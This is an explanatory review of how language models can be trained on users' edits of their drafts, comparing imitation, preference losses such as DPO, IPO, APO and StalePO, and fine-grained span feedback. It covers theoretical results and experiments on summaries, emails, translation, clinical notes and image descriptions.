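In the cactus answer, the user replaced "day" with "fortnight" and "shade" with "sunlight". Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of all ten words in the edited sentence, including the eight the user did not change. Preference training uses both sentences in a loss such as DPO, with the edited sentence as the preferred one.

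The third method reduces the edit to a single number, the edit distance, which here is 2. The developer trains one model to predict how much editing any draft would need, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model write drafts that are predicted to need little editing. The edit distance measures how much the user changed but not which words.

The methods also differ in how they use a draft that the user didn't edit. SFT treats it as a good example, and the cost method gives it a cost of zero. DPO gets no training signal from it, because the two texts are identical and the loss stays at 0.69 whatever probabilities the model assigns.

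None of the three methods corrects for an employee who always leaves the main request at the bottom of the email. SFT teaches the model to put it there. DPO gets no direct evidence about the request's position, because it is the same in both texts. The cost method treats any email the employee sends unchanged as perfect.

### A rule for how users edit

To compare the methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about users. Let $q(e \mid x,d)$ be the probability that a user with request $x$ turns draft $d$ into text $e$. Their balance equation is

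$$\frac{q(e \mid x,d)}{q(d \mid x,e)} = \frac{\pi^*(e \mid x)}{\pi^*(d \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal model, which keeps the expected editing effort low while staying close to the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the ideal model would write a short email three times as often as a long one, users turn the long email into the short one three times as often as the reverse.

The Bradley-Terry model follows in a few steps. A pair of texts can enter the data in two ways. Either the starting model writes $d$ and the user turns it into $e$, or the model writes $e$ and the user turns it into $d$. The probability that $e$ is the edited text, and so the winner, is therefore

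$$P(e \succ d \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d \mid x)\,q(e \mid x,d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d \mid x)\,q(e \mid x,d) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid x)\,q(d \mid x,e)}.$$

The balance equation lets us replace the two editing probabilities with $\pi^*(e \mid x)$ and $\pi^*(d \mid x)$. The ideal model is the starting model with each text's probability multiplied by $\exp(-c(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled, where $c(x,y)$ is the expected cost of editing text $y$. After substituting this, the starting model's probabilities cancel and leave

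$$P(e \succ d \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,d) - c(x,e)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with lower editing cost in place of higher reward. Suppose the starting model writes the long email four times as often as the short one. Users then see the long email four times as often, and they are three times as likely to shorten it as they are to lengthen the short one. The short email therefore wins in 12 of every 13 such pairs, or 92%.

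The derivation justifies using DPO on edits even though the model wrote only one of the two texts. But it depends on the balance equation, which Misra and colleagues don't check against people's edits. In their very simple example of a user who satisfies the equation, one text is best, all the others are equally bad, every change takes the same effort, and $\beta$ must have a particular value.

### What the theorems predict

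Each of their three main theorems gives a number of edits large enough to bring the trained model within a chosen distance of the ideal. In all three, halving that distance takes about four times as many edits, but the theorems differ in their other conditions.

With SFT, collecting more edits removes only part of the shortfall. The model learns to write like the edited texts, which may themselves be far from ideal. As before, let $\gamma$ be the smallest probability that a user turns a draft into the best text. The guarantee then includes an extra shortfall roughly proportional to

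$$(1-\gamma)\,D(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi^*),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the starting model and the ideal one. If $D$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, this product is 0.1. If $\gamma$ is only 0.1, the product is 0.45, and another million edits of the same kind won't reduce it. The developer can reduce it by collecting edits to the trained model's own drafts and training again. Misra and colleagues prove that the average shortfall approaches zero if the developer keeps doing this.

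DPO has no such extra term, because it requires only a label for which text is better. The number of edits it needs depends on how well the pairs cover the texts that a trained model might write. For example, edits to formal letters may provide little information about text messages. The proof for DPO relies on the balance equation.

The cost method has no extra term either, and its proof doesn't need the balance equation. The method needs fewer edits when the starting model already writes good texts reasonably often and the cost is easy to predict, for example from a few features such as length. The version in the proof is pessimistic and assigns each text the highest cost consistent with the data, so that the language model can't gain by writing texts whose cost is unknown.

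In theory, SFT should do well when users repair drafts thoroughly, and DPO should do well when they repair them only partly but the pairs have broad enough coverage. When neither condition holds, the cost method may still work if costs are simple. The theorems give a sufficient number of edits for each method, but a method may need fewer, so the one with the weaker guarantee could do better in practice.

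### Thorough users and partial users

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on the summary and email tasks of Gao and colleagues, in which the user has a different set of hidden preferences for each source of documents. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B simulated the user. Thorough users applied every preference for the source, while partial users applied a random selection each time. The training data for each kind of user came from 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails.

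The trained models then wrote 200 new documents for each task. A thorough user edited all of them, whichever kind of user had supplied the training data. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. This ratio can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
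|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT did worse after partial edits, especially for summaries. This also happened in both tasks when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, acted as the test user.

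The evidence that DPO handles partial edits better than SFT is mixed. DPO beat SFT on emails with either test user. On summaries, its advantage of 0.83 to 0.93 is unreliable because the SFT result varied by about 0.19 between runs. With Llama as the test user, the two methods scored 0.78 and 0.77.

The theory also doesn't explain why training on thorough edits with DPO produced worse summaries than no training. Unstable training may be part of the reason. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off their answers once the repetition began.

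Misra and colleagues call the methods in the last two rows of the table ensembles. The first trains one model on a weighted sum of the DPO and SFT losses. It was by far the best method for summaries, but when trained on partial edits to emails, it did no better than the untrained model.

The second ensemble keeps the SFT model, the DPO model and the combined model, and chooses one of them to write each new draft. After each model has had one turn, it picks the one with the lowest value of

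$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $C$ is the total cost of editing that model's drafts so far, $N$ is how many it has written, $t$ is the number of the current draft, and $\alpha$ sets how much to explore. The first term favours models whose drafts have needed little editing, and the second gives models with few drafts another chance. Trying the worse models has a price, which is why switching did worse than the combined model on summaries. But it reduced editing by at least 17% in every column compared with no training, whereas each of the other methods had a column where it barely helped or made things worse. The paper emphasises that switching had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but the two ensembles were practically tied on this, at about 0.16 each.

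No humans took part, and Misra and colleagues never ran the cost method because it was hard to implement. The partial users were also more helpful than some people would be, because they chose preferences at random and so every preference showed up in some of their edits. The employee who never moves the request would not show that preference in any edit, however many emails the developer collected.

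### Facts the model couldn't have known

Training a model to imitate edits may also teach it to invent facts, because people often add facts when they edit that the model may have no way of knowing. If a doctor adds a test result that isn't in the patient's notes, for example, the model may learn to invent test results. The experiments couldn't show this because the simulated preferences all concerned style and presentation.

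In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient visits in which clinicians had edited notes drafted by software. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one clinical change that the software's input didn't support. They couldn't publish those notes, so they built an artificial test from public hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written.

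SFT on these edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the records. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, a score for matching medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38 out of 1, while its accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label each change, undid the unsupported ones and trained on the remaining changes. This kept most of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy.

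Nurse practitioners compared the summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine cases. The sample was small, and the labels were imperfect. In one check, 78% of the labels matched clinicians' judgments of whether a change was supported.

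The researchers tested only SFT. Preference training would probably have a similar problem, since the text with the unsupported fact would still be the preferred one. Before using either method, a developer would need to check each added fact against the model's input.

### Imitation first, preferences second

You can also run SFT and preference training one after the other. Berger and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Tower-Base, a multilingual model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. They used 7,000 post-edits of German translations and 9,290 of Russian ones.

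For preference training they used identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. DPO always benefits from widening the gap between the two texts, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap. In the notation used earlier for DPO, its loss is

$$\Big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Berger and colleagues chose it because the post-edit always wins, so DPO would have no reason to stop. The table shows scores out of 100 from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that estimates translation quality, here without seeing a reference translation:

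| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| SFT, then IPO and SFT losses together | 97.6 | 94.8 |
| The human post-edits themselves | 97.0 | 93.8 |

Without SFT, preference training largely failed for Russian. The untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the sentence it was given, and IPO barely corrected this. IPO can train a model to rank a post-edit above a machine translation while both remain very unlikely, so the model keeps writing something else. SFT made the post-edits likely, and IPO could then refine the result. In German, where the model could already translate, IPO alone did as well as SFT.

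In both languages, translations from the model trained with SFT and then IPO scored higher than the post-edits it had learned from. This fits the idea that a model can learn from preferences how to improve beyond its examples. But no people judged these translations, and the researchers used a smaller version of the network that scored them to decide when to stop training.

SFT on a post-edit usually makes the original draft more likely too, because the two are so similar. Preference training can correct this side effect. In Russian, SFT raised the probability of the machine translations even more than that of the post-edits, although the model was never trained on the machine translations. On the German test set, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the machine translation in 58% of pairs before training, 62% after SFT, and 70% after SFT and then IPO.

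### How both texts can become less likely

Because a draft and its edit are so similar, training against the draft may also make the edit less likely. When Berger and colleagues used IPO alone in German, both the post-edits and the machine translations became less likely. They suspected that lowering the probability of the machine translations had also lowered that of the post-edits. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some support for this. It found that a training step that makes one text more likely also makes lightly edited versions of it more likely.

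This can happen because IPO, like DPO, controls only the gap between the two texts. If the texts begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both probabilities and cancel out of the loss. For the cactus answer, the loss doesn't depend on how likely the model is to begin with "Water your cactus every", so the whole gap has to come from the words after that. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in Berger and colleagues' experiments, the IPO loss as written is lowest at a gap of 5. If an edit changes only the last word, reaching that gap means making the new word about 148 times as likely relative to the one it replaced.

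In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) give an example of a small edit that DPO failed to learn. They trained a Llama model on 800 post-edits covering eight languages. The two versions of one German sentence differed only in the word "turncoat", which the machine had left in English. After DPO, the model still scored the faulty version slightly higher. Their own method tended to improve on DPO by less in languages where drafts and post-edits were more alike. Their data may also have included unedited drafts, since one of the paper's two sample pairs has the same German sentence on both sides.

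When the preferred text becomes less likely, the lost probability has to go to other texts. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the other texts are equally good, but they may be much worse. In one experiment, the researchers trained small models to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". In one of them, OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

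A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents each answer by two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how mild:

| Answer | Negative | Mild | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 1 | −1 | 60% | 23% |
| Never | 3 | 0 | −3 | 30% | 2% |
| Yes | −2 | 0 | +2 | 10% | 76% |

Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it along the difference between them, which is −1 for negative and +1 for mild. Each answer's score changes by its dot product with that difference. For "Yes" the change is $(-2)(-1) + (0)(1) = 2$. Each answer's probability then changes in proportion to the exponential of its score change. "No" goes from twice as likely as "Never" to about 15 times as likely, as intended, but "Yes" gains the most because it is the least negative answer.

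Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request and marked refusals as better. In more than 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals, so one refusal had to be marked as the worse answer. After training, the model refused 33.4% of the requests, down from 74.4%.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similarity in meaning between the two texts as an important cause of displacement. This might suggest that edits are a poor source of preference pairs, but it depends on what kind of similarity matters. Razin and colleagues tested several measures on ordinary comparison data, and edit distance didn't predict which pairs would cause displacement. What did predict it was a score based on how the model represents the texts internally:

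$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal representations over all the tokens of the preferred and rejected texts. The first term is high when the two sums are large and point the same way, and the second subtracts the preferred text's overlap with itself. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected text, because more tokens make a larger sum. An edit that cuts a long apology also produces a pair with a longer rejected text, so it may be riskier than an edit that adds something. This is a guess, because none of the pairs studied were human edits.

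In the refusal experiment, filtering the training pairs prevented the drop in refusals. The researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, and the model then refused more requests than before training. Adding an SFT loss to DPO also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

### Choosing which way to move

Another solution is to specify whether each text should become more or less likely. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that the right choice depends on how good the model already is. Suppose the edited texts usually deserve 8 out of 10 and the drafts 6. Making the edited texts more likely would improve a model whose answers deserve a 5 but worsen one whose answers deserve a 9, even though the edited texts are better than the drafts.

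Their anchored preference optimization (APO) has a version for each case. With $r_w = \beta\Delta(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\Delta(y_l)$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text. APO-down tends to lower both, but the rejected text's more. At the start of training, the two terms in APO-down's loss cancel for the preferred text, so it lowers only the rejected text's probability. As the gap between the two texts widens, the second term weakens and the first begins to lower the preferred text's probability too.

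D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses on 32,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that GPT-4-turbo had improved with small revisions. The pairs of original and revised answers resemble human edits, and the revisions were generally better than what Llama could write. On a benchmark of hard questions, the best APO-zero model gained 7.65 percentage points and the best DPO model gained 0.55. The best model trained with APO-down, which pushes in the wrong direction for this data, lost 1.05 points.

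The benefit over DPO was much smaller on a later version of the benchmark, at 5.95 points against 5.05. The researchers also picked the best of 18 saved models from each training run, which inflates every method's score. Still, the results show that a model can learn a lot from similar pairs if the loss pushes it in the right direction. When GPT-4-turbo wrote new answers instead of revising the model's, both DPO and APO-zero made the model worse on the first benchmark. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think this is because new answers differ in many irrelevant ways, and the model learns those differences too.

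### Edits of an older system's drafts

Companies often replace their models faster than they can collect new edits, so the edits they have were made to the outputs of a weaker model than the one they want to train. APO-down was designed for this case. Dhaipule and colleagues at Amazon call these edits stale preferences, and their method for using them, StalePO, dates from September 2026.

The researchers wanted to improve GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using post-edits of translations by older systems. For Hindi, another language model selected about 24,000 post-edits in which the translator had made the style more conversational or fixed punctuation, two areas where the new model was still weak even with the company's style guide in its instructions. For Turkish, the researchers used 10,000 unfiltered post-edits.

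They first measured how closely the Hindi post-edits followed the older systems' drafts. The average translation edit rate (TER) was 43% between a post-edit and the older system's draft, and 52% between the post-edit and the new model's translation. The post-edit was closer to the old draft in 55% of cases, closer to the new translation in 24%, and equally close to both in the rest. This supports the idea that the post-editors kept much of the old wording, though some of the difference could come from the new model choosing unusual words.

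The training objective has three parts, one for each way in which Dhaipule and colleagues think DPO fails on such data.

1. **A downward push.** StalePO uses the APO-down loss, so the model learns that the post-edit beats the old draft without learning to write either of them.
2. **An anchor.** Before training, the researchers save the new model's own translation of each text, $y_b$. If training makes this translation less likely than it was, the loss adds a penalty of $\max(0, -\Delta(y_b))$. If the translation becomes more likely, there is no penalty.
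3. **Control at each token.** Two models can give a whole sentence the same probability while differing a great deal at individual words. StalePO therefore adds a term to $r_w$ and $r_l$ that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones at every position. Since the loss pushes both scores down, it also discourages these movements.

The anchor limits the damage likelihood displacement can do. In Razin and colleagues' models, probability moved away from both texts, and nothing controlled where it went. StalePO does much the same by design, but it protects the translations the model already writes well.

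Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 5,000 test segments in each language on seven points, including style, fluency and accuracy. The main result was the share of segments that passed all seven. The table shows changes for Hindi in percentage points compared with the untrained model:

| Training | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the post-edits | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
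| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Downward push only | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| DPO with anchor | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| DPO with token control | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO, with all three | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |

No single part achieved much alone. The paper concludes that all three are necessary, but the downward push and the anchor produced half the gain without token control. The anchor seems essential, since StalePO stayed close to the untrained model without it. The researchers didn't test the anchor and token control together without the downward push.

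Professional translators reviewed 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points on all seven checks, close to the automatic result. They found that fluency improved by 37.3 points and style by 15.9. For Turkish, where the new model was already stronger, the automatic gain was 4.6 points, and nobody checked it by hand.

The gain in Hindi came with a drop in accuracy of 5.4 points in the automatic evaluation and 3.5 in the human one. The model had learned to simplify, and sometimes did so where it shouldn't have. Most of the errors the translators found were minor, typically words left untranslated, and outright mistranslations hardly increased. This trade-off may be a good one for a shopping website but might not be for medical instructions.

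A developer who scored these models against the post-edits would have chosen the wrong one. The next table compares closeness to the post-edits with the results of the seven checks. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference, so a higher score means a closer match, whereas a lower TER does:

| Training | TER | BLEU | Change on all seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|
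| None | 51.6 | 37.4 | – |
| SFT | 50.2 | 45.8 | +1.8 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 39.1 | −0.4 |
| Downward push and anchor | 56.8 | 41.0 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | 53.5 | 36.4 | +14.9 |

SFT looks best on both measures because it trains the model to reproduce post-edits. StalePO has the lowest BLEU score, partly because it follows the style guide where the post-editors didn't. For "enter", the guide calls for the English word in Hindi script, but the post-edits use a formal Hindi word. The reversal isn't complete, since the model with only the push and the anchor has the second-highest BLEU score in the table. Still, it is a good reason not to judge a newer model against old post-edits. The same caution applies less strongly to the edit costs in Misra and colleagues' simulation, because the user there edited each trained model's own drafts.

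Amazon doesn't allow the researchers to publish the actual pass rates, so a reader can't tell whether the 14.9-point gain took the model from poor to mediocre or from good to excellent. They trained each model only once, and the variation they report comes from having each model translate the test set five times.

StalePO suits a model whose translations are better than the post-edits in most ways and worse in a few. A model whose translations are better in every way has nothing left to learn from the edits. If they are worse in every way, Dhaipule and colleagues recommend training the model to imitate the post-edits instead. To find out which case applies, a developer can have translators compare a sample of old post-edits with the new model's translations, without telling them which is which, and judge style, fluency and accuracy separately.

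## Experiments that set edits beside comparisons

A model that improves after training on edits might have improved more with comparisons, so testing which works better requires training the same model on each. A few research teams have done this, and others have tested comparisons against error markings or against edits that a model made from people's comments. The more detailed feedback usually produced better results, but seldom in tests that used the same drafts and the same amount of people's time for both kinds of feedback.

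### Rewriting what people disliked

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) had experts edit long answers in *AI-slop to AI-polish?*, but *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* argues that this is too demanding to scale well. In its experiment, people pointed out what was wrong with an answer and a model made the changes.

The researchers started with Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and papers about AI. GPT-4.1 wrote difficult requests based on each document, such as designing staff training for a restaurant from a customer's review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, then wrote two answers to each request. Four annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in both answers and ticked their reasons on a list that included "It's too wordy" and "I just disagree with it". They also chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7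 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

Llama received each of its answers with one annotator's marks and the reasons for them. It had to fix the disliked passages one at a time, in the order they appeared, and write out the whole answer after each fix. The 277 marked answers produced 1,303 steps.

The researchers used these chains to make different kinds of training pair. One model learned from 277 ordinary comparisons between two answers. Others learned to prefer the answer after its first fix to the original, the fully rewritten answer to the original, or each version in the chain to the one before. Four people then made 263 comparisons between the trained models' answers to 40 new requests. An automatic judge based on GPT-4 made another 2,898. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, with 95% confidence intervals for how far each model's human rating was from that of the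 best model:

| Training | Elo, people | Difference from the best | Elo, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on full rewrites | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Comparisons | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit only | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1634 | – | 1629 |

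On the usual Elo scale, the 169-point gap means that people would prefer the stepwise-edit model's answer to the comparison model's about 73% of the time. The interval for that gap is 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81%. The automatic judge's ratings gave a gap of 253 points, with a narrower interval of 207 to 291.

The 60-point lead of first edits over comparisons is less certain, because 263 judgments spread over seven models leave only about 13 for each pair.

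Marking the passages added little work. Annotators took 455 seconds to mark two answers and choose between them, 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took just to choose. Each session produced one comparison and an average of 9.4 stepwise edits, so the paper calculates that its method is more than nine times faster per training pair. But it also warns against relying only on the number of pairs, and its results support that warning. Using all 1,303 steps instead of 277 raised the human rating by only 14 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

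It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the human feedback. Llama wrote all the edits, and asking a model to revise its own answers may help by itself. The researchers didn't check this by training a model on revisions Llama had made without anyone's comments. They also didn't test edits in people's own words, which might contain things Llama would never have written.

The model trained on comparisons also skipped SFT on the fully rewritten answers, which the other models went through before learning from pairs. SFT alone didn't help (it gave a rating of 1377, against 1383 for the untrained model), so skipping it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But SFT could still have prepared the other models to learn from pairs, as it did for Berger and colleagues' Russian translations.

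The choice of loss mattered too. The researchers tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate data, which was DPO for the comparisons and APO-down for all the edits. When they used DPO on stepwise edits, the model's writing sometimes broke down completely. A developer who trained on edits with ordinary DPO might therefore end up worse off than one who had collected comparisons. The researchers tested only an 8-billion-parameter model and don't know whether the most capable models would benefit.

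### Correcting false statements about images

In an earlier experiment, reported in *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had human annotators correct hallucinations, which are statements that don't match the image, in about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a model that describes images. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

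Yu and colleagues argue that because corrections change only the false passages, they keep a model from learning differences unrelated to accuracy, such as a phrase that happens to be common in the better answers. This argument assumes that annotators don't also polish the style.

Their version of DPO gives extra weight to the words that changed. Let $y_u$ be the unchanged tokens of an answer $y$ and $y_c$ the changed ones. In place of the ordinary log probability of the answer, the loss uses

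$$\frac{1}{|y_u| + \gamma |y_c|}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big],$$

with $\gamma = 5$. The corrected cactus answer has two changed words out of ten. Counting words as tokens, those two would receive 10/18 of the weight, or 56%, instead of 20%. In practice this made little difference. When people checked 146 answers from each model, 55.5% contained a hallucination after training with the weighted loss and 57.5% after ordinary DPO, a difference of three answers.

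The figure was 74.7% before any of this training. Corrections account for only about half of the improvement, because the researchers had also fine-tuned Muffin on a standard set of questions about images, which alone lowered the figure to 65.1%. The benefit of the corrections is clearer for objects. The share of answers that got an object wrong was 33.6% at the start, 34.3% after the question training and 21.9% after the corrections. The fall from 33.6% to 21.9% is the 34.8% reduction that the paper's abstract gives for hallucinations in general.

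Yu and colleagues tested corrections against comparisons by replacing their data with 2,200 comparisons from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. They found that 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as roughly ten times as many comparisons. But LLaVA-RLHF had worked with a different model, so the two datasets differed in more than the type of feedback. The test also didn't account for people's time. Checking every statement in a description and correcting the false ones probably takes longer than choosing between two descriptions, though perhaps not ten times longer.

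How much the corrections helped varied across other models. With LLaVA, another image model, they reduced the share of answers with hallucinations by only 5.9% and the number of hallucinations by 13.8%, both in relative terms. Yu and colleagues also applied the method to stronger models to build OmniLMM-12B. Of the objects it mentioned, 4.5% weren't in the image, compared with 7.5% for the version based on Muffin and 24.5% for Muffin itself. But OmniLMM-12B had a better starting point, and no version of it trained on comparisons is available.

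### Giving each passage its own reward

Knowing where an answer goes wrong can also help with reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF gives the language model a single reward, at the last token of its answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead gave a reward at the end of each passage. They used a separate reward model for each kind of fault, so the reward at token $t$ is

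$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to passage $j$, $T_j^k$ is the position of the passage's last token, and $w_k$ is the weight of that kind of fault. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the answer is "Cacti store water in their stems. Water them every day." The reward model for facts gives +1 to a sentence it classifies as correct and −1 to one it classifies as false, and its weight is 0.5. The first sentence should therefore receive 0.5 and the second −0.5.

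One experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that when a reward is given matters even if the total stays the same. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity score $P$ between 0 and 1. One version received $1 - P(y)$ at the end of each text $y$. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the score of the text before that sentence minus the score with it included. The sentence rewards add up to a constant minus $P(y)$, so both totals penalized toxicity equally. The average toxicity of the worst of four attempts fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards.

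Unlike the first experiment, the second used feedback from people, on long answers to factual questions. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false statements and missing information in one answer, then wrote a corrected version of it. The same group also compared four answers in pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average, so this is one of the few experiments in which people spent about the same time on comparisons as on more detailed feedback.

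People then compared answers to 200 new questions. They rated the model trained on markings better in 61 cases, the model trained on comparisons better in 49, and the two equal in the rest. The difference could easily be chance. The model trained on markings had a clearer advantage in completeness, with 39 wins to 19. It also made fewer factual errors and included less irrelevant or repetitive text. The model trained on comparisons made fewer factual errors than before but included more irrelevant or repetitive text.

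The comparisons may have been too inconsistent to learn from. A reward model trained on them predicted people's choices correctly only 57.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The reward model that scored only completeness, and so did not have to balance different kinds of fault, was correct 70.9% of the time.

Separate rewards also let a developer change the balance between qualities after collecting the feedback, whereas a reward model trained on overall comparisons has that balance built in. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, but also less accurate and less complete. The experiment used T5-large, which was small even for 2023, and the markings came from paid workers instead of the people asking the questions.

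### Two uses of the same annotations

Another way to keep human effort equal is to train on the same annotations twice, once in full and once after reducing them to comparisons. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (*Learning from Others' Mistakes*, 2024) did this with about 28,000 English-to-German translations and 31,000 Chinese-to-English ones. Professional translators had already marked the errors in each and judged how serious they were.

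One model learned directly from the markings. For each marked passage, the loss is

$$-|w| \log(1 - p_{\text{span}}),$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability of the whole passage given the words before it, and $|w|$ is 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major ones. Since the loss applies to the passage as a whole, the model can work out for itself which tokens to avoid. For example, suppose a translation wrongly says "disguise" instead of "adversity", and the model writes "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The mistake is in choosing "dis". Once that token is there, "guise" is a perfectly good way to continue, and the model shouldn't learn to avoid it.

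The model learned to imitate everything before the first error. After that error, it ignored any words the translators hadn't marked, because those words continued a sentence that already contained an error. Ignoring them helped a great deal with German but not with Chinese.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues added up the errors in each translation and trained another model with DPO to prefer translations with lower totals. The table shows scores from two neural networks that estimate translation quality. MetricX is better when lower, and COMET when higher:

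| Training | English to German, MetricX | English to German, COMET | Chinese to English, MetricX | Chinese to English, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| SFT on all the translations | 3.57 | 0.481 | 4.25 | 0.255 |
| DPO on error totals | 3.79 | 0.455 | 4.07 | 0.113 |
| Error markings | 2.94 | 0.507 | 4.09 | 0.277 |

Error markings clearly beat DPO in German. In Chinese, the two tied on MetricX, but error markings scored far higher on COMET. COMET is the safer guide here because MetricX's developers had trained it on some of the same annotations. The experiment did not include human evaluation of the results.

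Much of the benefit may have come from knowing which translations not to copy. When Zhang and colleagues added human reference translations to the data and used SFT only on error-free translations, the German MetricX score was 2.95, compared with 2.88 when they trained on error markings with the same additional data. The DPO pairs also weren't real human comparisons. Someone choosing between two whole translations might forgive three small errors in the one that reads better, but an error total doesn't reflect that.

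### Corrections in simulated control tasks

Corrections had no such advantage when programs supplied the feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested six types of feedback in ten control tasks, mostly simulated robots learning to move. For a comparison, the program picked whichever of two short stretches of movement earned more reward. For a correction, an expert controller started from the same position as the robot and replaced the whole stretch, so the corrections were closer to rewrites than to small repairs. The program kept the replacement if it earned more reward than the original.

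Although at least one other type of feedback matched or beat comparisons in each of several tasks, rewards learned from corrections followed the true reward less closely than those learned from comparisons. The researchers think this is because corrections depend on what the expert happens to do. The expert's movement wins every pair, so a reward model could learn to recognise the expert's habits instead of what makes a movement good. A model trained on edits could similarly learn to recognise how editors write. The practical harm was limited, however, because a reward that followed the true one poorly could still train a robot well.

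The researchers then added random errors to the rewards used to generate the feedback, which reversed some of the pairs. Pairs whose two members were similar in quality were the most likely to flip. As the errors increased, rewards learned from comparisons became noticeably less accurate. With corrections, a moderate amount of error sometimes made the trained robot perform better. The researchers suspect that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to differences between very similar movements. This might also apply to lightly edited text, but the experiment did not test text.

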